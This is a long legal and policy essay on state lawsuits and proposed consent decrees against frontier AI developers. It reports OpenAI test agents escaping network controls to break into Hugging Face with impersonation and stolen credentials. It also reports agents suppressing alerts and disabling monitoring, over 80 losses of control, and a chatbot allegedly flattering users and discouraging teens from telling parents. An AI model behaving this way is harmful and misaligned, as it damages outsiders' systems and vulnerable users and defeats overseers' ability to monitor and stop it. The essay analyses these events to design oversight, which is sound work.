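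The subpoena does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said it would respond "constructively". It had a reason to cooperate because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors dislike unresolved legal risks.

### The eight October suits

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which contrasts the group with the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023.

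Eight states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

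The states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT, stronger protections for users, civil penalties and damages. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). California's November suit concerns danger to the wider public as well as to ChatGPT's users, including danger from cyberattacks, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

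OpenAI replied that its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. It said teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, mostly for learning and similar purposes. But that average is weak evidence about the minority of heavy or vulnerable users the lawsuits concern.

OpenAI also wants rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. This is a fair objection to regulating by lawsuit, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors. Levy notes that Meta had the same concern after its August settlement over children's safety and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures.

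### Which court decides

The only ruling so far in the states' cases against OpenAI appears to be about which court should hear Florida's case. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where Judge Aileen Cannon took over, WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The company argued that the suit raised questions of federal law because Florida accuses it of breaking the federal children's privacy law.

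Florida had prepared for this by stating in its complaint that it was making no federal claims and was using the privacy law only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under state law. In September the federal court sent the case back to state court, holding that it had no jurisdiction over such claims and that federal law had not completely displaced them (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims. The ruling probably encouraged other states to rely on their own consumer laws.

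### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A family that sues over a death usually has to show that the death would not have happened without the chatbot and that the company could have foreseen that kind of harm. In a private suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

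The number of suicides among ChatGPT's users cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to them. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans kill themselves each year, so roughly 700 suicides a year would be expected among 5 million users even if ChatGPT had no effect. Users' conversations with ChatGPT are much better evidence. A jury can read them to see whether ChatGPT urged someone to get help or helped them plan a suicide, though it must still decide what the person would have done without ChatGPT.

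Florida can reasonably argue that the harm was foreseeable. Its complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. OpenAI did not need to know about a particular gunman to foresee that some users would ask for such advice. But Florida would still have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the shooting, and some of that information may have been easy to find elsewhere.

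The deceptive-practices counts avoid most of this difficulty, because Florida only has to show that OpenAI's claims were likely to mislead reasonable consumers. OpenAI could reply that phrases like "core to our mission" are too vague to be false, and that ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes. The notice helps OpenAI defend against complaints about wrong answers, but a parent would not learn from it that the chatbot might encourage a child's suicidal thoughts.

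### Product or speech

OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment in the shooting suit. The plaintiff, a widow, argues that free speech cannot protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The ruling in Garcia's case helps the widow, but it came early in that case and does not bind other courts.

The Garcia judge's distinction between design and ideas is useful but hard to apply to a chatbot. An age check or an alert to parents is clearly part of the design. A tendency to flatter people is also a design choice, but it shows up only in what the chatbot writes. Florida's request about first-person language is especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it would have a court dictate ChatGPT's wording. The deception counts are also safer on free-speech grounds, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading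 advertising.

### What a settlement could turn into a consent decree

The states' requests would become a consent decree only if OpenAI agreed to them and a judge entered them as an order. That could have happened if Altman had accepted Uthmeier's invitation.

Uthmeier said he wants OpenAI to pay and to change ChatGPT, according to the Ocala Gazette's *Florida sues OpenAI, citing FSU shooting*. A consent decree could include the payment, but its lasting effect would come from its rules on OpenAI's conduct.

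| Requested term | Who asked for it | How easily a judge could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent before collecting data from children under 13 | Florida | Easily, because the complaint lists specific steps |
| No minors on ChatGPT | Florida | Fairly easily, if the decree says how to check ages |
| No false claims about safety | Florida | Case by case; the law already forbids them, but a breach would also be contempt |
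| No prolonging of conversations to keep users engaged | Florida | With difficulty, because a useful follow-up question also prolongs a conversation |
| No new models without independent guardrails | Florida | Only if the decree names the guardrails and who approves them |
| No self-improving models without proof of alignment | Some of the eight states | Hardly at all, because experts have no agreed test |

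The terms about children and advertising, areas where states have long experience, are the easiest to enforce. The terms about new models could affect many more people, but as written they are too vague, the same flaw that led a court to throw out the FTC's order against LabMD.

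## OpenAI's agreement with California and the lawsuit after its agents' cyberattack

In October 2025, before any state had sued it, OpenAI promised California in a memorandum of understanding that its directors would put safety ahead of profit. Nine months later its AI agents attacked another company's computers, and in November 2026 California sued. The agreement is the closest test so far of whether an authority can supervise a frontier developer without a court order.

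### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a business under the nonprofit's control. In 2025 it wanted to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have objected because he supervises charities that hold assets in the state. His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records his agreement not to object, in return for a list of commitments from OpenAI.

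Under the agreement's most unusual term, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. Directors of an ordinary company are expected to weigh profits, so the rule should make it easier for OpenAI's directors to defend delaying a lucrative model.

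The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee reviews how the company develops and releases models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and must receive the information its directors get.

The memorandum also requires senior company staff to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI has to provide "timely information about its operations" for those meetings and publish a report on its mission every year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in its own rights as a shareholder, or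 a move of either organization's headquarters out of California.

### What the memorandum lacks

No judge entered the memorandum as an order, so OpenAI would not be in contempt of court if it broke the terms. The memorandum sets no penalties and appoints no monitor. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that require 21 days' notice. The experts have no right to inspect how OpenAI tests its models, and OpenAI has no express duty to tell the state when a test goes wrong.

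The memorandum is still stronger than the letter that the fictional Marlow sent to Ohio. California and OpenAI agreed that a San Francisco court would resolve any disputes, and neither can end the agreement alone. California could probably ask that court to order OpenAI to keep a promise it made in the memorandum.

Even then, the rule about considering only the mission would be hard to enforce, because California would have to prove what directors were thinking. A director who approved a hasty test to beat a competitor would have broken the rule, unless the director sincerely believed that humanity benefits when OpenAI stays ahead.

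Delaware reached a similar arrangement. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, whose attorney general represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case is everyone. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists much the same commitments as California's agreement, including the mission rule and the committee's power to halt releases. California signed an agreement with OpenAI, while Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings made the commitments a condition of her "Statement of No Objection". She announced no penalties or monitor either.

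### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the models were running with reduced safeguards and got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, the platform that hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for internal research.

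The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

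OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. OpenAI disclosed its role publicly on 21 July. Safety researchers use the term "loss-of-control incident" for an event like this, in which AI agents act outside the limits their developer set and the developer fails to stop them in time.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had paused some of its training for that long. The company also tightened its controls on internet access and added monitoring. OpenAI (2026) said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review of the incident, and that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, would separately assess how the models had behaved. The pause resembled Wells Fargo's growth cap in that it stopped a profitable activity until the company had made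 repairs, but OpenAI itself decided when the repairs were good enough.

### What critics found when they checked the promises

In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had criticised the restructuring, published a review of whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments to California and Delaware. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, and call the restructuring "a major loss for the public". One of them, Tyler Whitmer, is also a lawyer for the nonprofits that sued OpenAI and four other developers in November, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

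The reviewers gave a verdict on each of 20 commitments.

| Verdict | Commitments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit still controls the company |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Regular meetings with the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain or still to be determined | 3 | A second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board |
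| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission in safety decisions |

These critics had strong reason to look for violations but did not establish a clear one. However, they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of OpenAI's commitments. They had to presume compliance with many of the others because the relevant contracts, meetings and board decisions are secret. The attorneys general may know more, but the public cannot tell whether they have checked.

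The best evidence that the safety committee has real power is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. He said that the committee had formally requested delays to models "two times", that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody at OpenAI had resisted. Little is known about when the delays happened or why. The committee's authority dates from September 2024, more than a year before the memorandum, so it might have delayed the same models without any agreement with California.

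The power to halt releases could not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI was still testing the models. The committee could have demanded safer tests, but only if it knew there was a problem. On 27 June, according to the review, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack.

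The reviewers also doubt that the committee has enough support. Its members are part-time directors, and the reviewers found no public sign of staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so his remark is weaker evidence of neglect than the reviewers suggest.

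OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It had not done so when the review appeared, though it had added two directors to both boards. In September every director except Kolter served on both, so the nonprofit's directors were mostly supervising themselves.

### California's complaint

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November in the San Francisco court that the memorandum names for disputes.

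The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the Civil Code lets the state act against a public nuisance. Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing, and ran them without proper monitoring in an environment they could escape.

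According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, the state alleges that OpenAI deceived people by describing its tests as secure and closely monitored, and acted unfairly by building very capable models without safeguards to match. The state's nuisance claim is that the break-ins interfered with other people's property and that further tests endanger Californians whose devices are connected to the internet.

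California also treats the agents' deception as OpenAI's own. The agents allegedly got into other organisations' systems by impersonating people and using stolen or false credentials. If a court accepts this argument, a developer could be liable for a fraud that none of its employees planned. That would partly close the gap in the law for AI agents that cause harm when their developer has made no false claim about them.

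As Vinyas points out, most of the other states' suits mention such incidents mainly because OpenAI did not tell its customers how unsafe its models were. California's case is mainly about outsiders, such as the owners of the systems that the agents attacked. This lets the state avoid the hardest question in the chatbot cases, whether ChatGPT caused someone's death. OpenAI acknowledges that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the parties will argue about whether OpenAI took too little care and whether its public statements were misleading.

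### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of many incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua reported.

If the 27 are among the 80, OpenAI had publicly disclosed at most about a third of them. The number is a poor guide to how dangerous the others were, because an agent briefly reaching a forbidden website and a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents could each count as one loss of control. OpenAI may also have had defensible reasons for keeping some incidents private, such as giving an affected organisation time to repair its systems.

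The state says it cannot judge the other incidents either, because OpenAI refused to give it detailed information about them. It alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No judge has yet decided whether OpenAI's response was inadequate. Large companies often take months to produce documents, so seven weeks is a short time to conclude that OpenAI was obstructing the investigation.

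If the allegation is true, it also reflects badly on the memorandum. The quarterly meetings were supposed to keep the attorney general informed about OpenAI's operations, but within a year he had subpoenaed the company to find out how often it had lost control of its agents, and then sued it, partly because he was dissatisfied with the answers.

### What California wants, and from whom

California asks the court to forbid the practices the state considers unfair or deceptive and to order OpenAI to abate the nuisance. Vinyas calls these requests "somewhat underspecified". The state also wants OpenAI to repay money it obtained unlawfully and give up any resulting profits. Those profits could be hard to identify because the main model in the attack was not for sale.

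The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the state has sued two defendants, so each violation could cost $5,000. The full penalty again depends on how a court counts violations.

| If a court counted as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each action the agents took in the attack | 17,000 | $85 million |
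| Each Californian who saw a misleading claim, supposing there were 10 million | 10 million | $50 billion |

The first three amounts would barely affect a company of OpenAI's size. The last would be enormous, but it depends on the claim that OpenAI misled people, not on the attack. The deception claim may therefore matter most to the size of any penalty, while the nuisance claim is more directly aimed at making OpenAI's tests safer.

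The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. California named no executive, whereas Florida is suing Altman personally. California also listed 100 unnamed "Does", a common practice in the state that lets a plaintiff add defendants later, so it could still add executives.

Suing the nonprofit puts the attorney general in an awkward position. In the memorandum, he relied on the nonprofit to make sure the company operated safely, and he now accuses both of endangering the public. He is also responsible for protecting the nonprofit's charitable assets, and any penalty it paid would come out of them. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI at nearly $200 billion, so only a very large penalty would noticeably reduce its charitable work.

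### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company says it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations its agents had affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing future incidents (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

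OpenAI is right that its competitors have had similar failures. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, though Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Competitors' failures do not excuse OpenAI's, and California can sue other developers later.

The list of repairs is more useful to OpenAI in court, because a judge who believes the company has already fixed its tests may see less need for an injunction. The state responds that the problem continues. Bonta cites OpenAI's report in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

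### Why California relied on older laws

California based its claims on neither SB 53 nor the memorandum, its two newer instruments that deal specifically with frontier AI safety. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's technology may be new but the laws against harming and deceiving the public are not. This explains why the state thinks the older laws apply, but its reasons for preferring them can only be inferred.

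SB 53 probably applies poorly to this incident. KQED reported that the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI can be fined for breaking the safety framework it published to comply with SB 53, but that framework mostly covers models it has released, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI's older, stricter policy also covers models used internally, but Not For Private Gain thinks breaking it would not carry the same penalties.

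The state might have had a better claim under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about safety, but it could have won at most a fine of $1 million per violation. The older laws let it ask for an order changing how OpenAI runs its tests, which is presumably what it wants most.

A claim under the memorandum would have been even harder, because none of its terms directly requires OpenAI to keep agents contained during tests. California would probably have had to show that directors put profit ahead of the mission, or that the company ignored the safety committee. It would also have needed internal records that it says OpenAI will not hand over. In the new lawsuit, a judge can order OpenAI to produce them. The memorandum does not bar the lawsuit, since both sides reserved their rights in any other litigation.

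The Unfair Competition Law is a consumer protection law, and MLex (2026) reported that some observers saw a possible mismatch between such laws and internal tests of products that are not for sale. OpenAI could argue that an experiment is not a business practice. California could reply that OpenAI runs experiments to develop products it sells, and that its customers relied on what it said about those products.

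The case may also be too slow to affect the models that worry the state. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, thought it unlikely to matter in time unless California asks for a preliminary injunction, which would apply before trial. No ruling on the complaint had been reported by late November.

Bonta could also reopen the memorandum. He agreed not to object to the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his rights. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI had already urged him to revisit the agreement before OpenAI sells shares to the public, according to the Economic Security Project. But undoing the restructuring a year later would disrupt a company with many new investors, and it would not by itself make the tests safer. The threat of reopening the memorandum would be more useful as a way to obtain the terms it left out.

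## What an enforceable order against a leading AI developer would need

A court order could supply the terms missing from OpenAI's memorandum with California. In this example, Marlow, the fictional chatbot company, is now a frontier developer with annual revenue of $10 billion. It tests its AI agents' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. The agents reach the internet and spend two days inside the servers of an Ohio payroll company, which notices the intrusion and traces it to Marlow. Ohio's attorney general sues. Marlow settles to avoid a trial, and a judge enters the settlement as a consent decree.

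| Term | What Marlow agrees to do | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Specific duties | Keep its test network off the internet, log every action its agents take, and show in a monthly drill that staff can halt all agents within ten minutes | FTC data security orders since 2019 |
| Incident reports | Warn the state and any affected organisation within 12 hours of the first alert, and send a full report within ten days | New York's 72-hour rule |
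| Monitor | Pay for an outside team, which the judge appoints, and give it access to logs, code, unreleased models and staff | Volkswagen's monitor |
| Named executive | Have its chief executive certify compliance every quarter | Facebook's 2019 settlement |
| Rising penalties | Pay $10 million for the first breach and twice as much for each further one | New York's RAISE Act |
| Pause | Stop hacking tests with reduced safeguards, and release no more capable model, until the monitor verifies the repairs | Wells Fargo's growth cap |
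| Revision | Return to the judge every year to update the technical duties, for five years | Disney's 2025 settlement |

### Duties a judge can check

The FTC's order against LabMD failed because it demanded reasonable security without defining it. A judge could use Marlow's server logs to check whether it had met its duties, without having to choose between two experts' ideas of what is reasonable.

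The monthly drill follows a proposal by Perez, who wants a legal duty to keep a working means of stopping an AI agent at every site where someone could halt it. He had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm. By their classification, nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the incidents. In the cases involving AI agents where a stop would have been possible, people mostly lacked the technical capacity and less often the legal authority. Language models can misjudge such cases, but the result is a reason to test whether Marlow's staff can halt its agents, as well as to write down who is allowed to.

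A list of duties may not cover the method the next agents use. Before the attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own. Few lawyers would have thought to forbid that in advance. Marlow's decree therefore also counts any unauthorised connection from the test network as a breach, however the agents made it. Volkswagen's civil decree had a similar safeguard. It required outsiders to measure new cars' emissions on the road.

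### Reports that arrive in time

New York's law gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, so a developer that detected a similar attack immediately could wait until it was over to report it and still meet the deadline. A short warning within 12 hours would give the victim a chance to defend itself.

A deadline that starts at discovery also benefits a company that does not look very hard for incidents. Marlow's 12-hour deadline starts when an employee or an automated alert first flags the activity, even if nobody yet understands it. The decree also has to define what counts as an incident. California and OpenAI are now arguing about losses of control that OpenAI did not disclose publicly, and they have no agreed list of what it should have reported.

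If every unauthorised connection brought a fine, Marlow would have a reason to hide the small ones. The decree could waive the fine when Marlow reports on time and was carrying out its listed duties, and impose it in full when a report is late or missing. Marlow might still stay silent to avoid bad publicity, so someone other than Marlow needs to read the logs.

### A monitor who can test the systems

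Boeing's consultant is not allowed to review engineering decisions, and Facebook's first assessor relied largely on what managers told it. Neither arrangement would have revealed a hole in a test network. Volkswagen's monitor had much better access, though the company withheld some information, citing legal privilege and privacy law. Marlow's decree would have to limit those exceptions in advance and let the judge settle disputes about them.

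Some evidence suggests that technical access helps assessors find problems. One employee of METR, an AI safety research group, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. An assessor who only checked that Anthropic had a monitoring policy would probably have found none of them.

A monitor with deep access is also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Marlow's monitor should therefore work on Marlow's premises, use Marlow's equipment, and never take copies of Marlow's models off-site.

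### The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two leading developers gave outsiders access in late 2026 without a court order. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access" to check its safety practices and report incidents. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay the same day.

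Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun this work. Under its standard of independence, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially. METR sent six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and they can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do.

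OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's terms in detail, and they differ from METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
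|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR takes no money from AI companies, but uses their models free | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Transluce, but nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can redact | Material in agreed categories, which Anthropic itself applies | OpenAI can request cuts to intellectual property and other non-public information |
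| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw the access | The pilot lasts six weeks, and the parties have not finalised a second one |

METR's first results under the new terms are mixed. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, which the redacted reports on Facebook never let the public learn.

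METR also published a conclusion that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked such a review completely. It had that right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but redacted nothing.

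OpenAI's programme is narrower. Sam Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments.

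Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that let the team publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team establishes it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it breaks Altman's promise. He also considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

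A harsher critic, Gyges (2026), rejects the whole comparison with bank supervisors in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and is too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote this before METR published its November reports, which suggest that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. The point about authority still stands, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave and a bank cannot do that to its examiners.

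Marlow's decree would remove that power. Only the judge could dismiss the monitor or approve a disputed redaction, and the state would receive the full report. OpenAI's evaluators have a weaker form of this protection, since Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. Perez would go beyond individual orders and give regulators and independent evaluators a legal right to the evidence they need. EconoTimes reported that Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December how governments could fund such evaluators and keep them independent.

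### The executive who signs

Like Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook, Marlow's chief executive would sign the quarterly certificates and risk personal penalties for a false one. The head of security should not sign instead, because that person may lack the power to delay a test or a release. Critics thought the security chief in the SolarWinds case lacked this kind of power.

Reed and colleagues doubt that companies can predict and control what AI agents do. They also see a deeper problem with naming a responsible person, and quote a warning from a review for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that regulators may struggle to identify who is responsible for an AI system's decision.

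That would be a good reason not to make Marlow's chief executive certify that its agents are safe. The decree can instead require the chief executive to certify facts that a person can check without predicting an agent's behaviour: that the drills took place, that the monitor received the access it requested, and that Marlow reported every alert on the agreed list.

A chief executive may respond by having ten subordinates sign the certificate first and then claiming to have relied on them. The decree could require the chief executive to meet personally with the monitor before each signature. It could also forbid Marlow and its insurers from paying the executive's penalty for a false certificate, much as federal rules forbid banks from paying their executives' civil penalties.

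These duties would be narrower than some proposals for new law. The strict liability for developers that Krook proposes and the criminal penalties that Florida's attorney general wants would apply even to companies that had never signed a consent decree, so they would need legislation. A certification duty needs only Marlow's agreement and a judge's approval.

### Penalties that rise with each breach

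New York's RAISE Act raises its maximum fine only once, after the first violation, while Marlow's fines would keep rising. The first, $10 million, equals about nine hours of its revenue. Because the amount doubles each time, the *n*th fine is

*F(n) = $10 million × 2ⁿ⁻¹*,

so the fourth is $80 million and the eighth $1.28 billion.

Even this scale starts too low for some violations. If skipping a safeguard saves Marlow $12 million and the chance of a penalty is 25 percent, the fine must exceed $48 million to deter the violation, and only the fourth fine is that large. A monitor who raised the chance of a penalty to 75 percent would lower the minimum to $16 million, which the second fine exceeds. A company that thinks ahead would be more careful than these figures suggest, because each fine also raises the next one.

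The decree must define a single breach, or the parties will repeat the argument over whether Reader's Digest had committed one violation or nearly 18 million. For Marlow, each missed report or drill could count as one breach, as could each day of an unauthorised test. A fine that doubled daily would become absurdly large within weeks, so the daily amount would have to stay fixed. If Marlow treated the fines as a cost of doing business, the judge could still hold it in contempt.

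### Pausing work until the repairs are verified

The pause would make delay expensive for Marlow, as the growth cap did for Wells Fargo. Unlike OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, Marlow could not decide for itself when to resume. The monitor would first try to break out of the repaired test network and report the result to the judge.

If the decree paused only Marlow's hacking tests, the company might release a model without knowing how dangerous it was. The decree therefore also bars Marlow from releasing a more capable model until the tests can safely resume. Existing customers keep their current products.

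The monitor could also be too slow, or reluctant to approve a restart for fear of blame. To limit delay, the order could let Marlow ask the judge to decide if the monitor had not done so within 30 days of Marlow's request. Most existing rules on AI are little help in drafting such a term. Perez examined 40 laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop and when the system may run again.

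### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The US government stopped a leading developer much faster in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

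The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding. It did not publish the directive or state its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier had recognised the risks of frontier models but did not specify who could order a company to withdraw one. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

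Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages, with the last on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Perez gives the government some credit for this, because most rules about stopping AI include little about a staged return based on evidence. By comparison, California sued OpenAI almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the changes the FTC proposed in 2023 to Facebook's order still do not bind Meta.

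Acting quickly matters when a model can already do serious damage. But outsiders cannot tell whether the danger justified withdrawing these models from every user, and a government could use the same power, without explanation, against a company it disliked. Anthropic itself accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as a law set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

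Marlow's decree could provide some of that speed by letting the monitor order an immediate halt to a particular test or agent. The monitor would have to give written reasons within a day, and the halt would lapse after ten days unless the judge extended it. This power would apply only to Marlow. Perez proposes a general emergency power that would also cover the computing infrastructure on which agents run, which could help if a developer had lost control of its agents.

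### A date for revision

FTC orders normally last twenty years, far longer than any AI model stays in use. The *Rufo* test would give Marlow little help in changing its decree, because courts applying it ordinarily don't modify a decree over changes a party anticipated when agreeing to it, and Marlow expects its models to change. The decree therefore has to include its own procedure for revision.

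Each year Marlow, the state and the monitor would propose changes to the technical duties. The existing duties would apply until the judge approved new ones, so Marlow could not escape a duty by prolonging the negotiations. The order could also relax a duty once a condition is met, much as one obligation in Disney's settlement ends if YouTube adopts adequate age verification. For example, Marlow's monthly drill could become quarterly after a year without a failure.

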